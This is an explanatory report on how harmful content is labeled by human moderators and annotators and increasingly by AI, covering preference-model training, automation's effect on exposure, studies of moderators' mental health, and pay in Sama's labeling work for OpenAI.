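# Replacing human labeling of harmful content with AI, and who bears the costs that remain

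## How harmful content is labeled, and by whom

Social media platforms and AI companies pay people to review violent, sexual and hateful material and label it. A label is a recorded judgment about an item, such as "hate speech" or "response A is less harmful than B". Platforms use labels to decide which posts to take down. AI companies use them to train software to recognize harmful material, or to train chatbots not to produce it. People used to supply almost all of these labels, but AI systems now supply a growing share.

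Content moderators and annotators do the human part of the work. Moderators decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. The posts are usually live, so these decisions take effect at once. Annotators label, rank or write examples that developers use to train or test AI systems, and this work has no immediate effect on users. The labor rights group Equidem, which spoke with 116 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, makes the same distinction in *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

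Moderators and annotators can both encounter severe items, meaning items that show or describe extreme harm such as child sexual abuse, torture or killing. Moderators often have only seconds for each item, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency. Annotators may have to look for longer. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told AFP (2025) that labelers zoom in on the wounds of dead people to outline them for an AI system. Both jobs carry a risk of secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering.

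Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its detection software, so its moderators are in effect also annotators. Some workers also move from moderation to annotation. *Beyond Content Exposure*, a study of African moderators by Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), notes that moderators in Kenya later labeled descriptions of abuse and violence for OpenAI.

### From a reported video to a training set

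Suppose someone uploads a video of a stabbing to Facebook. Software checks it first, and Meta says its systems find and remove most violating posts before anyone reports them. If this video gets through and a viewer reports it, the software may still decide whether to remove it without human help. If the software cannot analyze the video well enough to decide, it passes the video to a person, a step called escalation.

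The video then joins a queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge and ranks them against others waiting for review. The ranking depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a video of a stabbing that thousands of people are sharing goes near the top. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about mild or harmless posts, and the company changed the ranking to correct that. The change makes sense for users, but it presumably also means that reviewers see fewer harmless posts between the bad ones.

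The reviewer watches the video and decides whether it breaks the rules. The same footage might be a news report, a scene from a film or a gang's boast, and the rules may treat each differently. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, a reviewer who cannot decide can pass the video to subject specialists or policy staff.

Once the reviewer has decided, developers can add the video and its label (such as "graphic violence") to a training set. Wrong labels would train the software incorrectly, so companies check reviewers' decisions. Meta regularly audits a sample of them, partly to find gaps in its own rules, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. When software makes the decisions, companies have people check a sample of them, called an audit sample, to measure the error rate. Companies also check labels against a golden set, a small collection of items labeled by experts.

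Good labels take a long time to produce. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* describes a workflow in which a policy team first labels several hundred representative examples. Expert reviewers train for about two months and then produce several hundred labels a week, with repeated rounds of review that each add weeks. Going from the first few hundred labels to several thousand takes months and raises the labeling cost about tenfold. Labeling also has to continue after that, because spam, hate speech and misinformation keep changing. According to TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, detection models get worse as their targets change and need regular retraining. That retraining requires new examples that someone has to label.

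### From a harmful prompt to a preference model

Training a chatbot requires a different kind of label. Suppose a chatbot receives a prompt asking how to poison a neighbor without getting caught. The prompt may come from a real user or from red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output. The chatbot generates two responses. In response A, it declines and asks what is going on with the neighbor. In response B, it names a substance and a dose. An annotator reads both and records that A is less harmful.

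Developers ask for a comparison because people tend to find it easier to choose between two texts than to give each one a consistent mark out of ten. They collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a preference model: a model trained on comparisons of responses, whose score then guides the training of another model. The preference model gives every response a number. If A scores a and B scores b, a common formula for the probability that an annotator would prefer A is

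P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the one an annotator chooses, and if one leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. During training, developers adjust the preference model so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices annotators made. After training on enough comparisons, the model can also score responses that no annotator has read.

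The chatbot's own training comes next. It responds to a large number of prompts, the preference model scores the responses, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No person needs to read anything at this stage. Because one annotator's reading of the poison recipe influences a very large number of later scores, people are exposed to much less harmful content than if they had to judge every response. But someone still had to read that recipe and thousands of others like it.

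AI feedback consists of labels or comparisons produced by an AI system instead of a person. Its best-known form is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. But people often return at the end of the process. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organization SOMO, Silva found that workers increasingly evaluate chatbots after release, for example by checking that they give no instructions for violence or self-harm.

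### Who employs the workers, and where

Most moderators and annotators work for a vendor, an outsourcing company that employs them on behalf of a platform or AI company. Others find tasks through online labor platforms, which treat them as independent contractors and pay by the task. GIZ describes vendor offices as more supervised, with managers, fixed shifts and short contracts, while workers on labor platforms are scattered and have the fewest protections. Technology companies also keep some small in-house teams for sensitive material, but these cost more.

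Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count relies on public information and is probably too low. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their workers may be elsewhere.

The client holds most of the power in this chain. A single technology company can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, and it usually has several vendors to choose from. Google accounted for about 30 percent of the vendor Appen's revenue, and when it ended their contract in 2024, Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody outside the company knows how many contractors lost work. Mark Graham, who directs the labor research unit Fairwork, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) that these jobs are very easy to move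 elsewhere and that this drives down wages and protections.

India, the Philippines and Kenya are the main centers of the lower-paid work, according to GIZ, with other hubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Venezuela and Argentina. Workers are typically between 20 and 35, and many have university degrees. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of moderators work for Western platforms. In Colombia, thousands more work on TikTok moderation, according to OSHwiki, an EU agency's encyclopedia of occupational safety.

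Kenya's role is fairly recent. Facebook contracted with Samasource, now Sama, in early 2019, and Sama recruited moderators from across sub-Saharan Africa and moved them to Kenya. Abdelkadir and colleagues list Teleperformance and Concentrix among the vendors now active in Africa.

Language partly determines where reviewers work. Meta sends a Tagalog post to a Tagalog speaker and hires Mexicans, rather than Spaniards, to review posts from Mexico. Reviewers anywhere can handle nudity because it needs no translation.

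### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of content moderators. The highest recent figure, over 500,000 worldwide, comes from *Data Workers Fight Back* (Adele, 2026), an article in an activist newspaper that gives no basis for it. Researchers have usually cited a figure of over 100,000. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) took it from earlier work by the journalist Adrian Chen, so it is old as well as rough. A total between the two seems plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on anything more exact.

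Company figures are firmer but incomplete. Meta said that in January 2022 its partners employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today (2026).

Annotators are even harder to count, because many work part-time and for several platforms at once. AFP puts the number of people who feed information into AI models in the millions. For the United States, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates 200,000 "earning opportunities" in 2024, after correcting for people with accounts on more than one platform. "Earning opportunity" is a looser term than "job", and the study appears on the website of Scale AI, a large annotation supplier with an interest in the result. Most annotators probably never see a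 severe item, because they do tasks like drawing boxes around cars or transcribing speech. The most useful figure, the number who label harmful material, is unknown.

### What older automation left to people

The earliest form of automation in this field compares files. A platform computes a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters derived from a file's contents, for each image or video that someone has already identified as illegal. It then blocks any new upload whose fingerprint matches. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms used some automation of this kind against copyright infringement as early as 2007, and from 2009 they publicly acknowledged using it on a large scale against child sexual abuse material.

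With file matching, no moderator needs to look at a file again after one person has identified it. But matching finds only copies, so it misses new material such as a newly filmed stabbing, whose fingerprint is not yet on the list of known files.

Classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, came next. Developers train them on a large number of posts that moderators have already judged, as Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* describes. Early classifiers each handled one kind of content, such as nudity or hate speech. Platforms typically removed posts that scored very high, left up those that scored low, and sent the uncertain cases in between to people.

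Many of the unclear cases depended on context. Meta gives the example of a racial slur, which can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. Similarly, words that are bullying between strangers may be a joke between friends. Steiger and colleagues add that the rules keep changing and that mistakes have serious consequences, so platforms wanted a person to decide the close cases.

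Classifiers also miss harmful content, and their published error rates are difficult to interpret. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.52 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). Taken at face value, these figures mean that Facebook's systems were seldom wrong when they flagged a post but missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules. YouTube, however, reported recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements, two figures so far apart that they probably do not measure the same thing.

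### Exposure removed, moved or concentrated

Newer AI systems can make some of the contextual judgments that classifiers left to people, and platforms are quickly handing over the work. Meta said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026 under its EU reporting, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1 percent were removed without human review. People were therefore involved in about six million removals, and moderators also watched an unknown number of posts that they left up.

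The records behind such percentages are also inconsistent. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but classified none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated.

The share of decisions that are automated, even if measured accurately, cannot show whether AI labeling removes human exposure to harmful material, moves it to other workers, or concentrates it on fewer people. On a hypothetical platform, 100 moderators review a million posts a month, 10,000 of them severe, so each moderator sees 100 severe posts on average. AI then takes over 90 percent of the posts, and the platform keeps ten moderators. If the AI handles mild and severe posts in equal proportion, 1,000 severe posts are left for people. The ten moderators still see 100 each, and the other 90 see none. If the AI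 instead clears only mild posts and escalates every severe one, the ten moderators see 1,000 each, and total exposure among moderators has not fallen. In either case, annotators in another country may first have had to label thousands of severe posts to train the AI.

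## What the work does to moderators' mental health

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which people keep reliving a terrible event, avoid whatever reminds them of it and remain on edge long afterwards. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, includes among the possible causes "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of other people's traumas, such as when police officers repeatedly encounter the details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. A moderator who reviews videos of killings all day can therefore be diagnosed with PTSD because of them, while a Facebook user who comes across one cannot.

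Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often this happens. Their results range from about 5% of moderators to more than 80%, depending on which moderators they studied and how.

### How other people's suffering causes symptoms

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the process that harms moderators as a form of learning. Someone who survives an attack links the fear they felt with whatever was around them, such as a smell or a street. Those cues can later bring back the memory and the fear, so the person starts to avoid them. People also learn fear by watching what happens to others. Someone who sees a serious crash on television may begin to avoid the intersection where it happened, which is sensible if the intersection is dangerous. Both kinds of learning involve the amygdala, a brain region important for fear. Moderators watch many such scenes,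 and presumably learn nothing useful about staying safe from most of them.

Only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD (Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of 4 percent). People exposed to trauma secondhand, as moderators are, develop lasting illness less often than people who were in physical danger. Moderators differ from paramedics and journalists in how much they see, which can reach hundreds or thousands of items a day.

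The symptoms moderators describe fit this account. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people from eight countries who reviewed child sexual abuse material. Images from work came back to them when they were near children or having sex with their partners. A couple had begun to avoid children. Some slept badly, and some women had become suspicious of men in general. The researchers could sort most of these complaints into the four groups of PTSD symptoms: intrusive memories, avoidance, darker moods and beliefs, and constant alertness.

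The interviewers did not test anyone for a diagnosis, and some of the 11 moderators seemed to cope well, often because they had learned to shut down emotionally during their first months. Some also said at first that the job had not affected them, but when the interviewers asked further, they gave examples of how it had. Surveys don't allow this kind of follow-up, so they may miss harm among moderators who are reluctant to admit it.

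### How many moderators are ill

Most surveys of moderators rely on short screening questionnaires. Gauthier and colleagues also used trained clinical interviewers to assess some of their participants, and the two methods produced very different results.

The larger sample consisted of 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The average participant was under 28 and spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two-thirds reviewed images or accounts of child abuse. Participants reported an average of 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks. On the questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5 percent for probable depression. More than two-thirds had moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, and 18 percent drank at hazardous levels. The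 paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8 percent, but this covers only the 90 participants who reported a trauma that met the diagnostic manual's definition.

The smaller sample consisted of 45 people near Seattle. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 labeled ordinary data or worked in technical support, for similar pay and hours. Among the moderators, 26.3 percent passed the questionnaire threshold for PTSD and 42.1 percent passed the one for depression. These rates are close to those in the international sample, although most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of those in the international sample earned $30,000 or less. But 15.4 percent of the Seattle comparison group also passed the PTSD threshold and 30.8 percent the depression threshold, and in such a small sample the differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

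When the interviewers assessed the same 19 moderators, they found one with current PTSD, while the questionnaire had flagged five. Screening questionnaires are meant to flag people who may be ill, and they usually flag some who are not. The 26 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of moderators with many PTSD symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues compare their rates with those in the general population, where at most 8.4 percent of people have PTSD in a given year and at most 10.4 percent have depression. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since almost a third of the technical support and labeling group would count as depressed by the same questionnaire.

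The interviews did show some differences between the groups. On a scale of PTSD severity from 0 to 80, moderators averaged 5.6 and the comparison group almost zero. The averages were 1.50 standard deviations apart, which is a very large effect by the usual conventions but partly a product of the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people they counted as having experienced a qualifying trauma, and only one member of the comparison group met that condition. The others presumably scored zero by default.

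The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and nobody in the comparison group did. Gauthier and colleagues report this as a risk about eight times as high, but a single case in the comparison group would have cut the ratio to about four. Eleven of the 19 moderators had a history of major depression, 2.15 times the rate in the comparison group (seven of 26). Nobody assessed the moderators when they were hired, so some of those episodes may have come before the job. At a follow-up three months later, the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms remained (an effect size of 1.21), but the gaps in depression and physical symptoms were no longer statistically significant. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

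Two British surveys used a different measure, the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about general distress in the past week. A score of 10 or below is normal, and 25 or above indicates severe distress. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues' *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024) surveyed 188 moderators anonymously online and found that 34.6 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Anyone who saw the invitation could take part, and moderators hurt by the job may have been more likely to do so.

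Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, addressed self-selection by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry. About 80 percent of its roughly 200 moderators answered, and the share with moderate-to-severe distress was lower, at 24.4 percent. Self-selection may explain only part of the drop, because the samples also differed in other ways. The company also approved the final manuscript. Even so, a quarter is probably a better estimate than a third for a company of this kind, where many moderators rarely saw anything distressing.

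### Moderators in Africa, and people who have left

African moderators report much more distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues asked 134 of them, from 12 countries, the same ten questions. Fifty-five percent scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, and more than a third scored as severe. More than a quarter said they were using drugs or medication to cope.

The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company, and Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are worse off than those elsewhere. They may well be, but the comparison overstates the gap because the two groups differed in other ways. Two-thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day. At the company, only 29 percent saw it at least once a day, and 44 percent saw it less than once a month or never. Most of the African respondents had also left moderation,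 whereas everyone in the company survey was still employed. Breaking the scores down by group gives a fairer comparison.

| Group | Survey | Average CORE-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| All moderators at one entertainment company | Spence and DeMarco | 10.7 |
| Moderators at that company who saw distressing content daily (adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job) | Spence and DeMarco | 16.9 |
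| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | Abdelkadir and colleagues | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | Abdelkadir and colleagues | 21.1 |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | Abdelkadir and colleagues | 25.9 |

Current TikTok moderators in Africa scored about the same as the company's moderators who saw distressing content every day. The groups are small and the adjustment makes the match inexact, but frequent exposure and having left the job may explain much of the apparent regional difference.

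The survey also found moderate-to-severe or severe distress in 78 percent of the Meta group, against 47 percent of the TikTok group. This gap may partly reflect who was surveyed rather than the platforms themselves, because all 49 Meta respondents had left the job, and former moderators tend to score worse than current ones. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because journalists had just revealed the location of a secret site and the company might have been watching its workers closely.

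The 47 percent is also probably mislabeled. It exactly matches the figure for the 34 former TikTok moderators, and it cannot be right for all 78 TikTok respondents, because the totals would not add up. About 38 percent of all TikTok respondents, current and former, had this much distress. If the published gap compares only former workers, it is less confounded than it looks, but the two groups may still have left at different times and for different reasons. Abdelkadir and colleagues found no significant effect of platform when they held the other factors constant.

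Among TikTok moderators, 47 percent of former workers had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 32 percent of current ones, and the groups' average scores differed by about half a standard deviation. Former moderators told the interviewers that they had suppressed their reactions at work and could no longer do so afterwards. One father said he had become overprotective of his young daughter, was afraid of blood and kept away from his family when he had flashbacks. A South African woman who had moderated videos of violence against women no longer went for evening walks or trusted Uber drivers.

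These accounts suggest that the harm outlasts the job, but part of the difference could have other causes. The most distressed moderators may be the first to leave. Losing the job is also distressing, particularly for people who had moved to another country for it, and former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. The number of months since leaving had no significant effect, so the survey shows no sign that people recover with time. However, participants were recruited through moderators' own online groups, and former moderators who have recovered may be less likely to stay in them.

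The highest rates come from medical reports that lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Nairobi filed in a lawsuit in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, wrote the reports. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people suing had volunteered for an assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81 percent of those assessed as having severe PTSD. The diagnoses also included generalized anxiety disorder and major depression, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation.

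People who are suing for psychological injury have a financial reason to emphasize their symptoms, and the healthiest claimants may not have volunteered. But selection among the claimants cannot fully account for the result, because 81 percent of 144 is about 117 people, which would be 63 percent of all 185 claimants even if none of the other 41 was ill. The assessments provide little evidence about moderators who did not sue. They therefore don't support the claim by Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, that the work inflicts lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who moderates Facebook. Some claimants had also been out of the job for little more than a year, which is too short a time to show that their PTSD is lifelong.

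### Content or workplace

People in this debate agree that the work exposes moderators to terrible things, but they disagree about how much of the damage to moderators' mental health comes from what they see and how much comes from quotas, managers, insecure contracts and isolation.

The main evidence that the content itself harms moderators is that those who see more of it tend to be worse off. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who saw distressing material daily had an average distress score of 16.9, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but nearly all of the increase is between the weekly-or-monthly group and the daily group. Daily exposure may be much worse than weekly exposure, perhaps because people have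 no time to recover in between.

Abdelkadir and colleagues found a similar link in Africa. They measured exposure on a seven-step scale from "rare" to "multiple times a day", and each step up was associated with 0.9 points more distress when other factors were held constant. This implies a difference of about five points between the bottom and top of the scale.

The symptoms often have an obvious source in the content. One Kenyan moderator developed a fear of dotted patterns, which quotas can't explain, after seeing maggots crawl out of a decomposing hand. In court filings, the moderators also attribute their disorders to images of terrorism, murder and child sexual abuse, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

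In a 2024 survey, Spence and colleagues also found more distress among moderators who saw upsetting content daily. But the link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for three workplace factors: whether moderators talked to colleagues about upsetting material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that a good working environment protects moderators from the effects of the content.

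That conclusion goes further than the analysis allows. The researchers only added support to the model as another predictor. To show that support protects people, they would have had to test whether exposure does less harm to moderators who have it. The direction of cause is also unclear. Distress may cause moderators to withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, and the researchers suggest that trouble disengaging from work might be a symptom. If distress does cause the guilt, adding guilt to the model would hide part of the content's effect. The result is consistent with the workplace having a strong influence, but it does not show that the content is harmless in a good workplace.

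Gauthier and colleagues also argue that exposure alone does not determine who suffers. In their samples, the daily hours moderators spent on distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression. But most participants spent four hours or less a day on it, perhaps because their employers capped it, so the study could not show the effect of eight hours. Hours are also a crude measure, since an hour of nudity and an hour of torture count the same.

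The factors that did predict symptoms were mostly psychological. By far the strongest was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". In the international sample, moderators who scored one standard deviation higher on such thoughts scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on depression. This is not very informative, because such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression. General stress and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, also went with worse symptoms in most of the analyses. These factors still predicted symptoms three months later, although the researchers do not appear to have adjusted for initial symptoms.

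In both samples, moderators who saw their workplace as caring less about wellness tended to be more depressed, but the association was modest and did not appear for PTSD. None of the workplace measures predicted symptoms at the follow-up. The evidence for organizational causes, which the study emphasizes, is therefore weaker than its summary suggests.

The 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed make a stronger case, because they describe how the workplace hurt them. Some had applied for jobs that employers described as customer service or translation, and learned what the work was only after moving abroad. Several had expired work permits, which they blamed on their employer, and one said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Confidentiality agreements kept them from talking about what they had seen, and they distrusted the counselors at work. These conditions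 would harm people in any job, and they also take away what helps people cope with disturbing material, such as rest and someone to talk to.

Harmful content probably causes most of moderators' intrusive images and fears, while a bad workplace adds depression and exhaustion and makes recovery harder. In both surveys by Spence and colleagues, exposure to the content was linked to distress and secondary trauma but not to lower general wellbeing. In the 2024 survey, support from colleagues and guilt about taking breaks were linked to wellbeing. In Gauthier and colleagues' samples, workplace culture was linked to depression but not to PTSD. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the content or the workplace alone, but no study has tested it directly.

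### What each answer implies for automation

If the content causes most of the harm, AI can help considerably, provided it takes over the severe items. If it leaves those items to a smaller staff, fewer people would suffer, but each would probably suffer more. The four-point gap in distress between daily and weekly or monthly exposure at the company Spence and DeMarco studied gives a rough idea of how much more.

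If the workplace matters more than the content, handing decisions to AI does little by itself. The remaining moderators would have the same managers and quotas, with fewer colleagues to talk to and more reason to fear for their jobs. Those who lost their jobs would no longer see the content, but they might be no happier, since former moderators in Africa fared much better when they had found other work. Employers could also reduce much of the harm now, without new technology, by fixing work permits, relaxing confidentiality rules and letting people take breaks. Abdelkadir and colleagues worry that companies will prefer to improve their software because that is easier than changing how they treat workers.

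Several of the moderators interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues asked for software that removes the most extreme material without showing it to anyone and sorts the rest by type, so that they would know what was coming. One doubted that AI could ever handle everything and suggested a separate queue for dangerous material, with longer breaks for the few people who worked on it. Spence and DeMarco are more skeptical about AI filtering because moderators still have to review what it flags. That objection is weaker when the AI makes the final decision, as it increasingly does at Meta and TikTok.

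### Long-term effects and text-only work

The longest follow-up in any of these studies was three months, and it covered only the 45 people near Seattle. Nobody assessed moderators before they started the job, so researchers cannot tell how many were already depressed or had earlier traumas.

Comparing new moderators with experienced ones does not settle how the work affects mental health. Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the job and distress in their 2024 survey, while Abdelkadir and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who had done the work longer. Moderators who cannot bear the job tend to quit, so those who stay look healthier than the workforce as a whole. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies that follow workers from their first day until they leave. Ideally, such studies would continue for some years afterward.

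Researchers know even less about people who only read harmful content. All of the figures above concern moderators, most of whom see images and video. Gauthier and colleagues included data labelers in their comparison group, but chose people who did not expect to see anything distressing, so the results don't cover annotators who label descriptions of rape or instructions for murder. Some of the moderators whom Spence and Bifulco interviewed found text more disturbing than images.

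Spence and Bifulco also quote a moderator from an earlier study who worked on hate speech. Words and images from the job flashed into the moderator's mind without warning, and the moderator began checking white men's tattoos in the street for hate symbols. Gauthier and colleagues expect that red-teamers could face similar risks, though they did not study any. The annotators who compare chatbot responses mostly work with text, and nobody has measured how many of them develop PTSD or depression.

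## Pay and working conditions in outsourced labeling

Starting in November 2021, the vendor Sama had workers in Nairobi label harmful text for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time magazine, describes the project using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. The documents show both what OpenAI paid Sama and what the workers took home, which companies rarely publish together.

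### What OpenAI bought

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. Cleaning the training data by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI decided to build a classifier to detect harmful text. For this it needed labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI later built the classifier into ChatGPT to catch harmful output before users saw it. The labels also helped OpenAI remove such text from training data.

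OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labeled them in three teams, one for each subject. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. That is two to four minutes per passage by the workers' count and nearly eight by Sama's. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Nobody could properly read 250 of the long ones in a shift, so workers who labeled that many either had mostly short passages or skimmed.

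Some passages were also hard to classify. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of a rape later seemed to take part willingly. The document contains no reply. Workers earned commission for accuracy as well as speed, so an unanswered question like this could reduce their pay.

### How $12.50 an hour divided

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, a rate that also appears in documents reviewed for CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. Most of the workers were junior labelers, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and any commission. Sama disputes the hourly wages calculated from this pay and says workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it declined to say which jobs paid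 near the top of that range.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeler, minimum (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeler who exceeded every target (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 12% |
| Quality analyst who met every target (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16% |
| Lowest-paid worker, according to Sama | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest-paid worker, according to Sama | $3.74 | 30% |

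Sama explains the difference by saying that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. This is reasonable up to a point, since each hour of labeling also required a little of a supervisor's time. Suppose there was one analyst for every five labelers, and one team leader, paid at the top of Sama's range, for every ten. Take-home pay per hour of labeling would be $1.44 for the labeler, $0.40 for the analyst and $0.37 for the team leader, or $2.21 in total. Doubling this to allow for taxes, pensions and insurance gives $4.42, which leaves about $8 for offices, equipment, counseling, management and profit. These staffing ratios are guesses, and an outsider cannot separate Sama's profit from its overheads without seeing its accounts.

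The workers' share appears larger when calculated from the contract total than from the hourly rates. OpenAI said the partnership was worth about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour would buy 12,000 hours, or about 37 shifts for each of 36 workers. But the project ran for about four months, long enough for each to work more than 80 shifts. Sama may have billed for only part of the workers' time, or some workers may have joined late or had other projects. If all 36 earned a junior labeler's $240 a month throughout, their pay came to roughly $35,000, or 23 percent of what OpenAI paid. The labelers' share was therefore probably between a tenth and a quarter.

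The $70 bonus was the only part of the workers' pay that depended on how disturbing the material was. It came to about $3.50 a shift, or roughly two cents per passage at the pace the workers described and five cents at the pace Sama described.

### Complaints, and the early end of the contract

All four workers told Perrigo the work had scarred them mentally. They could attend counseling but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said they could only join group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had left pay and counseling to Sama. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

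Some of the workers later asked Kenya's parliament to investigate the project. They said that 51 moderators had worked on Sama's OpenAI account and that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal some of the texts and images would be, according to *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*. In their petition, which Condia quotes, they said their temporary contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". OpenAI acknowledged that it had been "challenging work", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. The figure of 51 is higher than the three dozen labelers in Perrigo's account, perhaps because of staff turnover or because some had worked on images.

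In February 2022, Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or 56 cents each. A billing document listed some as images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its OpenAI projects, eight months early. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication and said it had never wanted the illegal images and had not opened them.

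Four employees said managers gave them another reason for the decision, which was Time's February 14 investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the article was published, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may well have played a part.

The cancellation ended the labelers' exposure to the material, but they bore much of its cost. Most moved to projects without the explicit-content bonus, which had made up more than a quarter of a junior labeler's combined basic pay and bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work had been a way to provide for their families. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would also give up content moderation, cutting some 200 jobs in Nairobi.

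### Who has described conditions elsewhere

One project with three dozen workers cannot show what is normal in the industry. Larger studies exist, but none used a random sample, because nobody has a list of the workers to draw from.

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines (another summary of the report counts 116 workers and leaves out Ghana). Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current or recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. Sama would not allow visits to its sites or a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork recruited through unions, worker groups and a public call on social media. In the United States, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), also recruiting through social media and worker networks.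 The Data Workers' Inquiry had 19 data workers in six countries, including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria, investigate their own workplaces.

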